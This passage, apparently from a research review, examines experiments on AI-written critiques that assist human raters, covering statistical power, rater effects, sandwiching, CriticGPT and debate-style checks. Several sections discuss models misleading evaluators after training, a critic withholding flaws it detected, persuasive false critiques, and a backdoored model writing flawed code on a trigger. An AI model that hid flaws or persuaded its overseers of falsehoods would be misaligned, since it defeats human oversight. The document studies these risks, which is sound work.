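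If developers had reported every flaw ChatGPT named and still found half of those it missed, they would have reached 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%. Their total of 50% implies that they found only about 14% of the flaws it missed, or about 22% if they kept 89% of those it named. These figures are rough because they combine averages with medians. The flaws ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, in which case developers working alone would have missed many of them too.

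Tufano and colleagues conclude that the reviews biased the developers, who found hardly any planted problems beyond those ChatGPT had named. If critiques of summaries have the same effect, raters will be more likely to miss flaws the critique leaves out. Assisted raters will also tend to miss the same flaws, because they all see the same critique.

The gaps in that list may follow a pattern. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models judging AI-written clinical notes are especially weak at noticing missing information. It contrasts them with physicians in another experiment, who missed omissions and factual errors about equally often. A rater who relied on such a critic to decide where to look would get little help with omissions, which are already hard to notice.

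### How to detect the effect

An experiment can detect this effect if it looks only at flaws that the critic did not name and compares how often assisted and unassisted raters find them:

attention effect = P(found | critiques of other flaws) − P(found | no critiques)

Researchers could plant two flaws in each summary, choose one at random, and withhold any critique that names it. One group of raters would see the remaining critiques and the other would see none. Both groups should have the same amount of time. If the group with critiques finds the unmentioned flaw less often, the critiques drew attention away from it. The flaw's difficulty cannot explain the difference, because both groups judge the same flaw.

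The test with corrupted translations comes close to this design, and assisted translators marked the unflagged damage more often. But the passages averaged only 18 words, and the inserted nonsense about squirrels is hard to miss once a reader reaches it. In a four-page answer, a critique of one paragraph could draw a rater much further from a flaw elsewhere. The published data from the 2022 study would allow a first test on longer texts, using only the misleading summaries whose planted flaw none of the displayed critiques mentioned.

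### Judging before seeing the critiques

Tufano and colleagues propose showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted comments. They did not test this, but other experiments suggest that order matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary influenced people's ratings more when they read it before user reviews than after. The user reviews showed no such order effect. Participants in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) gave estimates closer to a suggested number when they saw it before the background information. Both experiments changed only the order of reading, so they offer indirect support for having raters commit to a judgement first.

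Having raters judge each answer before they see the critiques also produces two ratings of it. Model developers can use the first to evaluate models without circularity, because the critiques haven't influenced it, and the difference between the two measures how far the critiques moved the rater. However, the rater has to search the whole answer unaided, which gives up any time the critiques might have saved. Raters may also dislike judging first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), software developers at a Swedish company generally preferred to have the AI's review at the start rather than ask for help when they wanted it.

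Some simpler remedies have done little. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. They offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% and tried making the first three figures wrong, which might have made people more careful, but neither had a meaningful effect. The translators, however, became more cautious for a while, accepting 84% of the tool's marks just before a corrupted passage and 73% just after it.

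The effort of disagreeing made more difference. When Beck and colleagues required people to correct any figure they rejected, people rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The "use" button in the 2022 interface likewise made accepting a critique easier than writing one. Beck and colleagues also found that participants who had expressed more skepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

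## Rater pools, sample sizes and short tasks

People differ in how they respond to suggestions, as the skeptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment showed, so an experiment's result depends partly on who took part and how many. Jain and colleagues had about 72 people in each group of their second wave. Saunders and colleagues used OpenAI's own contractors and do not say how many, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust their results.

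### What the error bars mean

Saunders and colleagues report that assisted raters found the planted flaw 45 ± 5% of the time and unassisted raters 27 ± 5%. The "± 5" is one standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the one that unlimited data would give. A 95% interval is almost twice as wide. Readers can easily miss that the bars in the paper's charts also show one standard error. If two such bars are equally long and just touch, the difference between the two averages has a p-value of about .16, so a small gap between bars doesn't mean the difference is statistically significant.

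The usual test divides a difference by its own standard error. If the two conditions are independent,

z = difference / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

This gives 18 / √(5² + 5²) ≈ 2.5 for the planted flaws. A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The table shows the same calculation for the other two outcomes that the paper reports with standard errors.

| Outcome | Gain with assistance | z | 95% interval for the gain |
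|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 18 points | 2.5 | 4 to 32 points |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.34 | 3.0 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.06 | 0.8 | −0.09 to 0.21 |

Given these figures, assistance very probably helped raters find planted flaws, but the gain could be anywhere from a few percentage points to a doubling of the unassisted rate. The evidence that assistance led to more valid critiques is somewhat stronger.

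Saunders and colleagues also list an increase in valid and novel critiques among their findings, but the data neither demonstrate it nor rule it out. If the true gain is 0.06, an experiment would need about 13 times as many summaries to have a good chance of detecting it.

The largest z-score, about 6, comes from the earlier test of four critiques against eight. Raters given eight critiques submitted 1.31 ± 0.08 critiques per summary, while unassisted raters submitted 0.74 ± 0.05. Nobody checked whether the submitted critiques were valid, so this is strong evidence only that raters given eight critiques submitted more.

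Treating the conditions as independent is probably too strict in one respect, because assisted and unassisted raters judged the same summaries and a well-hidden flaw is hard for both. Comparing the two results summary by summary removes the effect of that shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its sample-size formula for comparing two models on such paired differences. If the results for the same summary had a correlation of 0.3, the z for planted flaws would rise from 2.5 to about 3.0. But the calculation also ignores differences between raters, and accounting for them could lower z by more than pairing would raise it.

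### The people in the pool

The raters were contractors whom OpenAI hired and paid by the hour. All were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. The researchers sent them instructions and discussed tasks with them on Slack. To check the raters' work, the researchers generally gave 5% of tasks to ten raters and looked at how often they agreed.

The paper does not report how many raters took part in the assistance experiment, but the design required at least six, one per condition. The acknowledgements name 19 raters. That list begins with "including", so the pool may have been larger. Some of the 19 may also have worked only on the training data.

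Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarization systems and found that only 26 fully described how the researchers had divided the work among raters. Without that description, a study that collected three ratings for each of 100 summaries could have used anywhere from three raters to 300. The checklist in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices for generated text, includes the number of participants in the minimum documentation.

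If the 19 named raters wrote all 15,277 critiques of topic-based summaries used to train the model, they averaged about 800 each. With twice as many raters, the average would still be about 400. The raters were therefore very practiced critics, and the model learned from them what to object to and how to phrase it. Raters from elsewhere might find its critiques less persuasive because they have different standards, or they might gain more from the critiques because they have had less practice. The experiment had no outside raters, so it did not test either possibility.

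### Why more passages cannot replace more raters

Saunders and colleagues calculated some of their error bars by bootstrapping at the passage level and others as simple standard errors. To bootstrap, researchers draw passages at random from their data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they have a new set the same size as the original. They recalculate the result for that set, repeat this many times, and measure how much the result varies.

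Resampling the passages shows how much the result depends on which passages were chosen. But if each rater judged many passages, nearly every resampled set contains the same raters in similar proportions. If the most thorough rater happened to work mainly with assistance, that rater would raise the assisted average in almost every set, and the error bars would not reflect that chance assignment. A simple standard error has the same problem because it treats every rating as if it came from a different person.

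The size of the problem depends on how similar one rater's judgements are to each other. Suppose 20 raters judge 40 summaries each, half of the raters always have assistance and the other half never do. Suppose also that any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, because some people are stricter or more careful than others. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

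design effect = 1 + (ratings per rater − 1) × correlation

= 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9

effective number of ratings = 800 / 4.9 ≈ 163

The 800 ratings carry only as much information as 163 ratings from 163 different people. Standard errors calculated as if the ratings were independent are too small by a factor of about 2.2, so an apparent z of 2.5 is really about 1.1. Having these raters judge more summaries would help very little, because the effective number of ratings cannot exceed 200 (20 raters divided by an intraclass correlation of 0.1).

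The test with planted flaws was smaller than this example, which limits the effect of correlation between a rater's judgments. The paper does not give the number of misleading summaries, but percentages of 27 and 45 with standard errors of about five points imply roughly 80 to 100 in each condition. The z of 2.5 would fall below 1.96 if the design effect exceeded 1.7. With a correlation of 0.1, that would happen if each rater judged more than about eight misleading summaries in the same condition, or if there were fewer than about a dozen raters per condition. With a correlation of 0.3, three or four summaries per rater would be enough. The result would therefore remain significant with a moderately large pool of raters, but it might not with a very small one.

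Steen and Markert simulated evaluations in which all the summarization systems were equally good but raters differed in their standards and preferences. Significance tests that ignored those differences gave false positives up to eight times as often as they should have, which at the usual 5% level means in up to 40% of experiments. The problem was worse with fewer raters.

*Who and What?* (2026) reproduced an earlier analysis of labels from the POPQUORN dataset, at first allowing only for differences between items. When it also allowed for differences between annotators, none of the effects was still significant.

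Low agreement between individual raters matters less if there are enough of them. In Steen and Markert's experiments, 60 people rated the coherence of summaries on a seven-point scale and agreed only weakly about individual summaries. But when the researchers repeatedly split the data into halves with no raters or documents in common, the average scores of the five summary sources in one half had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the other. For a fixed budget, Steen and Markert recommend using many raters and collecting one rating per summary rather than several. The 2022 experiment used one rater per summary in each condition, which was efficient if enough people took part.

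### Raters who work in both conditions

Differences between raters distort the results less if every rater works both with and without assistance, on different passages. Suppose a thorough rater finds 1.2 flaws per summary alone and 1.7 with critiques, and a hurried rater finds 0.4 alone and 0.9 with critiques. Assistance adds 0.5 flaws for each of them. If only the thorough rater has assistance, the measured gain is 1.7 − 0.4 = 1.3. If only the hurried rater has it, assistance appears to reduce the count by 0.3. If both work in both conditions, the difference between them cancels out and the measured gain is 0.5.

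Saunders and colleagues do not say whether each rater worked both with and without assistance, though they could easily have rotated people between conditions from one question to the next. OpenAI's announcement refers to an "assisted group" and a "control group", which could mean two fixed sets of people or could just be loose wording. If the released data identify the raters, another researcher could calculate the gain for each person.

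Rotation does not remove every difference between raters, because some people may benefit more from critiques than others. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how serious such differences can be. Three Bangla speakers each rated all eight models' emoji summaries of 290 sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings. A test that treated the sentences as the sample found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but one that treated the three raters as the sample found none.

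With only three raters, that second test was very unlikely to detect a difference between the models, so it does not show that they were equally good. But the raters also agreed on which model was better in only five of the 28 pairs. Since each of them rated all the models, they were disagreeing about how the models compared, and differences in their general strictness were not the cause. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters for the same sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

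An assistance experiment has the same weakness if critiques make some raters more accurate and mislead others. Such an experiment needs many raters even if each rater works in both conditions.

### Why flaws were measurable and accuracy was not

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each condition is approximately

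n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired power. For planted flaws, with 27% and 45%, the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.197 + 0.248) / 0.18² ≈ 108

The 2022 test was close to that size, with roughly 80 to 100 misleading summaries per condition. If the true gain was 18 points, the test had about a 72% chance of producing a significant result.

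Accuracy is much more expensive to measure. When a panel of five unassisted raters supplies the reference labels, a true gain from 75% to 80% shrinks to a rise from 70% to 74%. Detecting it requires

n = 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.192) / 0.04² ≈ 1,970

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the percentages, so a gain less than a quarter as large needs about 18 times as many answers. If the reference labels were perfect, researchers could measure the full five-point gain with about 1,090 answers per condition, so the panel's mistakes nearly double the number of answers needed.

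With seven judgements for each of the 1,970 pairs of summaries, the panel also raises the total to almost 13,800. Saunders and colleagues write that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison, and at five minutes each, the judging would take about 1,150 hours. The 216 critique tasks for planted flaws would take about 23 hours at the speeds in the earlier test, not counting the time to write the summaries and check the critiques. Both time estimates assume that differences between raters add nothing to the uncertainty.

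These figures explain why the team could get a result from planted flaws but not from the comparison experiment it abandoned. An experiment with 200 pairs of summaries would have had only about a 14% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 74%, so it would usually have shown a gain "within noise" even if the critiques worked.

Small human evaluations often have too little statistical power to detect real differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used simulations to study a common design for rating generated text, in which three workers rate 100 items. For data as variable as most of the datasets it examined, that design had too little power unless two systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 2022 study, assisted raters' average mark for the model's summaries dropped by 0.7 points, or about 0.12 on that scale. An effect of that size can be real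 and important, but a small study could easily miss it.

### Tasks of six to ten minutes

The 2022 tasks took only about six to ten minutes, which limited how much time critiques could save. OpenAI calls the ease of the task an important limitation.

Reading critiques also takes time. If a rater spends 15 seconds on each of eight critiques, the list takes two minutes, or a third of a six-minute task. The rater finishes sooner only if the critiques save more than two minutes of other reading and searching. The code reviewers in the experiment by McAleese and colleagues took a median of around fifty minutes to write a critique, so two minutes would be only 4% of that time.

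The time measurements were also too imprecise to detect a small saving. In the earlier test, raters took almost the same average time with eight critiques as with none, but each average had a standard error of about 0.3 minutes. The 95% interval for the difference therefore runs from about 50 seconds saved to 50 seconds lost. Critiques could have made raters 10% faster and the researchers would not have been able to tell.

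Unassisted raters missed the planted flaw in 73% of cases, so assistance had plenty of room to help them find flaws. Saunders and colleagues' point that the easy task left little room for assistance to help is therefore truer of the time raters took than of finding flaws.

Short tasks let researchers collect far more judgements for the same money. The 216 tasks that took about 23 hours in the calculation above would take 180 hours at fifty minutes each. Assistance can save more time on longer tasks, but a study with a fixed budget then has fewer judgements with which to measure the saving.

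### The missing placebo

In the main 2022 experiment, unassisted raters saw nothing in place of the critiques. The list of critiques gave assisted raters specific objections, but it also signaled that the summary probably had flaws and made flaws easier to report. Comparing the two conditions therefore measures the combined effect of all three.

Other control conditions could separate the causes.

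| Possible control | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| General reminders, such as "Check the names and dates" | Whether specific critiques help more than a prompt to be careful |
| Plausible but false critiques | How often raters accept a complaint just because it is on the list |
| Critiques written by people | How the critic compares with a second human reader |

General reminders would make a more convincing placebo than critiques of an unrelated summary, which raters would immediately recognize as irrelevant. The abandoned comparison experiment included human-written critiques, but the main experiment included neither these nor a placebo. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare critiques with any other form of assistance.

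Some evidence suggests that the critiques did more than make raters more alert. More alert raters should have written more critiques of their own, but assisted raters wrote about half as many as unassisted raters. Alertness also doesn't easily explain cases where a rater adopted the critique that named the planted flaw. It could still account for part of the gain, since a rater who expects to find flaws may accept critiques more readily.

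Raters cannot be blinded to whether they are receiving help, and knowing this may affect their work. The contractors were in regular contact with the researchers, and the pool had judged thousands of the model's critiques during training. Some may have guessed that the researchers hoped the critiques would be useful and tried harder when they saw them. Others may have relied on the critiques to find flaws and made less effort.

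Raters who switch between working with and without critiques can more easily tell that the study is comparing the two. A rater used to critiques may put less effort into a summary without them, which would exaggerate the benefit of assistance. Or the rater may have learned from the critiques what to look for, which would make the benefit appear smaller. Researchers could detect either effect by having some raters work without assistance throughout and comparing their results with the unassisted work of those who switch.

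## What the results can show about supervising more capable systems

Given enough time, the raters in the 2022 experiment could have checked every summary against its passage without help. Supervising a more capable system may mean judging work that raters cannot check unaided, however long they take. Researchers cannot test critiques directly on a task that no person can do, because nobody could supply the reference labels. The case for using critiques in this way therefore rests on an inference from easier tasks, which needs four premises:

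- The gain from critiques carries over to tasks that raters cannot do themselves.
- The critic can detect the flaws that matter.
- The critic reports the flaws it detects.
- Raters can tell sound critiques from persuasive false ones.

If a rater would never find a certain flaw alone, the chance of catching it with help is

P(caught) = P(critic detects it) × P(critic reports it, if detected) × P(rater accepts the critique, if reported)

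If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of success, the rater catches only about half of such flaws (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). On an easy task, raters recover some of the missed flaws by finding them on their own, but they cannot do this on a task beyond their abilities. The formula also leaves out false critiques, so a test has to measure how often raters accept them.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

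Saunders and colleagues call their results a "proof of concept" for assisting human feedback, because critiques helped people find more flaws in topic-based summaries even though such summaries are not very hard for them to judge. They also warn that a positive result on an easy task might not recur on a hard one, where assistance is most valuable.

Harder tasks could make critiques either more or less helpful to raters. Raters miss more flaws on a hard task, which leaves more for a critic to add, but each critique may also be harder to check. A rater could check the critique about Yafa's father by finding one sentence in the story. But checking a criticism that a drug trial report used the wrong statistical test may take as much expertise as judging the report.

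In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying this problem through a method known as sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or their writing. The experts judge how well the non-experts did only at the end.

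Cotra gave the example of people with no medical training trying to get a language model to give only good medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical textbook. The model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with a great deal of outdated and false material. These people would be in much the same position as supervisors of a system with more knowledge than any human, except that doctors could find their mistakes afterwards.

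Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts. The questions were all multiple-choice. Some came from exams at levels from high school to professional. The others, which participants had five minutes to answer, were about stories of around 5,000 words. The model was a chat assistant built by Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked.

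| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either people or the model alone. They closed 55% of the distance between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the story questions:

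(75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) ≈ 0.55

(76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) ≈ 0.63

This is encouraging for the premise that help carries over to harder tasks, but the help was a conversation and not a list of critiques. The experiment was also tiny. Five people worked on each set of questions, and the researchers left out the best performer in each group, who had scored 84% and 89% alone and so did not count as a non-expert. Unaided participants could not search the web, which made them easier to improve on than DeepMind's fact-checkers. And everyone learned the correct answer after each question, so participants could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer would have no such feedback. (It may not have mattered much, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.)

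Participants also became too confident. The combined vote of the assisted participants reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 exam questions, but it was wrong on 19% of them (about 16). Bowman and colleagues therefore do not think their method is good enough for high-stakes use.

A more recent experiment, run by Wen and colleagues in 2025, did use critiques on questions that were too hard for most of its participants. This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who showed in 2024 how training can produce misleading answers. The participants were university graduates, most of whom had labeled data full-time. The questions were the last and hardest multiple-choice problems from Chinese high school mathematics exams, and reading comprehension questions from an exam for English majors. The exams' standard answers served as reference labels.

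Participants answered the questions alone, after reading two answers from a model, or after reading those answers and two critiques from the same model. Each critique compared the answers and gave its own conclusion. The models were a smaller and a larger version of Alibaba's freely available Qwen 2.5.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Person with model answers | Person with answers and critiques | Model's own critiques |
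|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 47.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 61.7% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 61.7% |

The people who read critiques were 5 to 9 points more accurate than the critiques themselves, so they were not just copying them. This is encouraging for supervision, because these people would have done badly alone. But most of their improvement came from seeing the model's answers, and the critiques added 3.1, 1.6 and 7.8 points. The percentages fit a set of 64 questions, so these gains amount to two, one and five more correct answers. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

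Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what makes supervision hard, because the one right answer is on the page and nobody has to decide whether an omission matters. Long research reports written by AI would be a more realistic test. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gave people critiques of such reports and measured whether their judgements improved, though one may exist.

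One difficulty is getting reference labels for long reports. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses human ratings of reports on PhD-level questions, and the raters agreed 68.44% of the time. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for such reports, warns that evaluators without expertise may miss subtle errors and omissions that a specialist would see, so it gives evaluators guidance on each topic and the errors to look for. In a sandwiching experiment, only the specialists could have that guidance until the end, because the experiment tests how well non-specialists do without it.

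### Finding the flaws that matter

The 2022 critic mostly raised points that some rater might have noticed. To help supervise a more capable system, a critic has to find flaws that people generally overlook. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. People would label the vulnerable programs as safe, and a model trained to predict those labels would learn to do the same. If the critic can identify the vulnerability, it might still help, because a programmer who reads its description could perhaps confirm that the vulnerability is real.

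The researchers looked for evidence that models get better at critiquing as their answers get harder to criticize. They had models at five capability levels write summaries and then critique them. The better models' summaries were harder to fault. Raters found nothing wrong with more than 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the worst model's. Yet when their summaries were flawed, the better models produced helpful critiques of them more often.

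That trend favors critiques, but Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to think it is fundamental, and that reinforcement learning might change it. Raters also decided which summaries were flawed and which critiques were helpful. If a better model made more errors that raters could not recognize, they would have counted summaries with only those errors as flawless.

McAleese and colleagues offer better evidence that a critic can find what people miss. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs planted in programs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and could run the code. The researchers attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to their shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could still outperform the critic.

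The bugs were hard for critics too, because the contractors who planted them were supposed to keep only those that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts. But people had thought of every bug, the programs were short, and the study did not look at bugs spread across many lines, which may be harder to locate or explain.

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also invent more, and the search procedure that McAleese and colleagues added to CriticGPT makes this trade-off adjustable. The software makes the model begin each comment by quoting part of the answer, and generates several versions of the critique at a time. A reward model, trained on people's rankings of critiques, picks the best ones for the model to continue. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the software chooses the one with the highest value of

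reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.7. With a length bonus of 0.05 per comment, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the software picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.2 per comment, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so it picks the long one.

Most of the evidence from that study concerns code. Outside code, the main result is that reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that CriticGPT had found a serious problem in an answer previously rated "flawless", compared with 6% when second raters saw no critique. When the researchers reviewed the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first, the critiques were more likely to have found a real problem and less likely to have invented one. But these open-ended answers had no independent labels, so the study can't show whether CriticGPT was good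 at finding problems or at persuading reviewers that they existed.

Models may have more trouble critiquing specialist writing. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), professionals scored a model's critiques of academic articles significantly lower than its abstracts of them, and the study concludes that the critiques were "hardly insightful". It did not test whether the critiques helped anyone judge the articles, and newer models may write better ones. Still, a model that can summarize a difficult text evidently cannot always find what is wrong with it.

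Another result adds to the doubts about testing detection only on planted flaws. In their 2024 training experiments, Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when given a certain trigger, but it did no better than chance on answers that had become misleading as a side effect of ordinary training. Critics work differently from probes but could fail in the same way.

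### Detecting a flaw without reporting it

Even if a model can in some sense detect that an answer is bad, its critiques may not explain why. People often have the same difficulty, as when they can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but can't say exactly how. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap between detecting a bad answer and explaining what is wrong with it by having the same model choose the better of two answers in two ways.

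The model wrote two summaries on the same topic. To measure detection, the researchers used the model's estimate of the probability that each summary had a flaw, and kept the summary with the lower estimate. To measure articulation, they had the model write a critique of each summary. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary whose valid critique described the less severe flaw. Raters then judged the quality of the summaries each method had chosen.

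If the model could put into words everything that its estimate reflected, the critiques should choose about as well as the estimate. The gap is the difference:

detection–articulation gap = quality when the estimate chooses − quality when critiques choose

The researchers measured quality in several ways, including the average mark out of 7 and how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one from the same model. By the second measure, choosing at random gives 50% and choosing perfectly gives only 75%. Half the time the chosen summary is the one it is being compared with, which counts as half a win. If a method picks the better summary with probability s, then

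win rate = ½ × ½ + ½ × s = ¼ + s/2

In an invented example, the estimate picks the better summary 80% of the time and the critiques do so 70% of the time. Their win rates are 65% and 60%, only five points apart, so quite a large difference in ability can look small on the chart.

Choosing summaries by a model's estimate of whether they were flawed worked better than choosing them by its critiques. More capable models wrote better critiques, but this gap stayed roughly constant. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even their largest models probably had relevant knowledge that they did not express in critiques.

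A repeat of the test on four artificial tasks, where software could check every answer and critique, gave mixed results. The models' estimates of whether an answer was flawed were better than their critiques on logic puzzles, but worse on addition and reading comprehension questions. The gap may have shrunk on most of these tasks as models became more capable, though it moved the other way on reading comprehension. So there is no general law that models detect more flaws than they can explain, or that the difference will persist.

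On summaries, choices based on critiques were worse than those based on the model's estimates, even though a person threw out invalid critiques first and nobody corrected the estimates. This may be partly because each summary got only one critique. When people saw eight critiques instead, the choices improved but apparently still fell short of those based on the estimates.

But the gap may also exaggerate how much the model was leaving out. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognize the style of a writer who tends to make mistakes, and rate a summary lower without having found a specific flaw to report. The estimate may also have missed the same errors as the raters, since it was trained to predict whether raters would find a flaw. Raters from the same pool then judged the quality of the summaries, so choosing summaries by this estimate would seem to work well despite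 the missed errors, while a critique that correctly named one of them might get no credit.

The gap matters because training can reinforce flaws that critiques never mention and raters cannot find alone. Saunders and colleagues argue, in a passage they call highly speculative, that closing the gap would let a model explain to people why each of its poor answers is poor. They do not say how to close it, and their approach cannot reveal problems that a model is unable to put into words.

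These experiments also tested only whether a model could report the flaws it detected. The 2022 critic was trained to imitate helpful critiques, and its training did not reward leaving flaws out. Bowman and colleagues count supervising systems that intentionally mislead people as part of the problem of scalable oversight. Such a system, used as a critic, could withhold a flaw that it had detected and was able to describe.

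### Persuasive but false critiques

In the test with planted flaws, assisted raters seemed able to reject many of the critic's bad suggestions. But that critic had not been trained to persuade, and the raters could read the passage themselves.

Training could make false critiques harder to reject. In the 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues, models answered a question and argued for their answer in writing, and evaluators chose between two possible answers. After the models were trained with a reward model built from the general public's preferences between chatbot answers, evaluators approved 70.2% of the models' wrong answers, up from 46.7%. Evaluators also became more confident in those mistakes, although they earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. They saw no critiques, so the experiment does not show that critics would learn to mislead in the same way. But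 a critique is also an argument, and a critic rewarded whenever raters accept its critiques is likewise rewarded for being convincing.

CriticGPT learned from human ratings through reinforcement learning, which can reward an eloquent critique even when it misses the bug. McAleese and colleagues reduced this danger by having contractors rank critiques of programs in which the contractors themselves had planted bugs. Because they knew where the bugs were, the contractors could tell when a critique had missed them. This protection works only if someone knows the flaw beforehand, and people supervising a system more capable than they are lack that knowledge.

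Recent evidence on persuasion gives more reason to worry. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) who had prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

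The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and a typical conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

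Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were linked just as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. An automated system checked the claims, and its mistakes would have weakened any real correlation, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

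Unlike raters, the participants were discussing political opinions, which have no reference label, and had not been asked to look for errors. A rater with a source text can check a critique against it, so the study is a poor guide to critiques like the one about Yafa's father. It is more relevant to critiques that raters cannot check, which will be more common on tasks beyond their abilities. If raters respond to the number of complaints as these participants responded to the number of claims, a long list of weak objections could lower a good answer's rating more than a single serious objection would lower a bad answer's.

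Skilled raters can filter out some false critiques. Contractors removed some of CriticGPT's false comments and still caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. But they could check a claim by running the program, and many critiques of reports or plans have no equivalent test.

Conversation may help where a fixed list of critiques does not. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment developed their own ways of testing the model. They asked it for quotations they could find in the story and restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer. Some asked a separate true-or-false question about each possible answer. Participants still sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, but they had methods that a rater reading a list of critiques lacks. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a single round of critique may be much weaker than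 an exchange in which a person can ask questions.

Another idea is to have a model criticize the critique. In the notation used earlier, a good answer x has to survive every objection y, and the human H judges each objection directly. With one more step, a second model can answer the objection with a rebuttal z:

∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z)

There must then be an answer for which every objection has a rebuttal that satisfies the human. The human has to judge only the rebuttal, which may be easier. Saunders and colleagues describe this as the next step after critiques, and Wen and colleagues set out to test it in 2025.

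When people wrote everything, each extra level improved accuracy. On easier mathematics questions, people who answered alone were right 66.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for those who wrote a critique comparing two other people's answers, 90.6% for those who compared two of these critiques, and 93.8% for those one level higher. But each level also uses the work of all the levels below it, so a judgement at the highest level takes about as much work as seven people answering alone. For the same amount of work, a majority vote among people one level down was right 91.2% of the time, so the advantage of the extra level was less than three points, or about two questions out of 64.

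When a model wrote the answers and critiques, people who also read its critiques of those critiques, the highest level, did slightly worse than people who read only the first critiques in all three comparisons in the table above. Accuracy fell from 56.3% to 54.7% and from 70.3% to 65.6% in mathematics, and from 67.2% to 64.1% in English. These drops amount to one, three and two questions, so they may be due to chance. Still, they suggest that adding layers of criticism may not reliably protect raters from false critiques, particularly if the model becomes a less useful critic at each level.

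### Testing all four premises together

None of these studies covers the whole inference. The table shows how they differ.

| Study | What people judged or answered | Open-ended? | Who or what supplied the reference labels | Did people see critiques? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Exam and story questions | No | Existing answer keys | No, they chatted with a model |
| McAleese and colleagues, code | Programs | Yes | Contractors who planted the bugs or had noticed them earlier | Yes |
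| McAleese and colleagues, other answers | ChatGPT answers, mostly not code | Yes | Nobody independent of the reviewers | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, 2024 | Choices between two answers, with written arguments; programs | Partly | Readers without a time limit; automatic tests | No |
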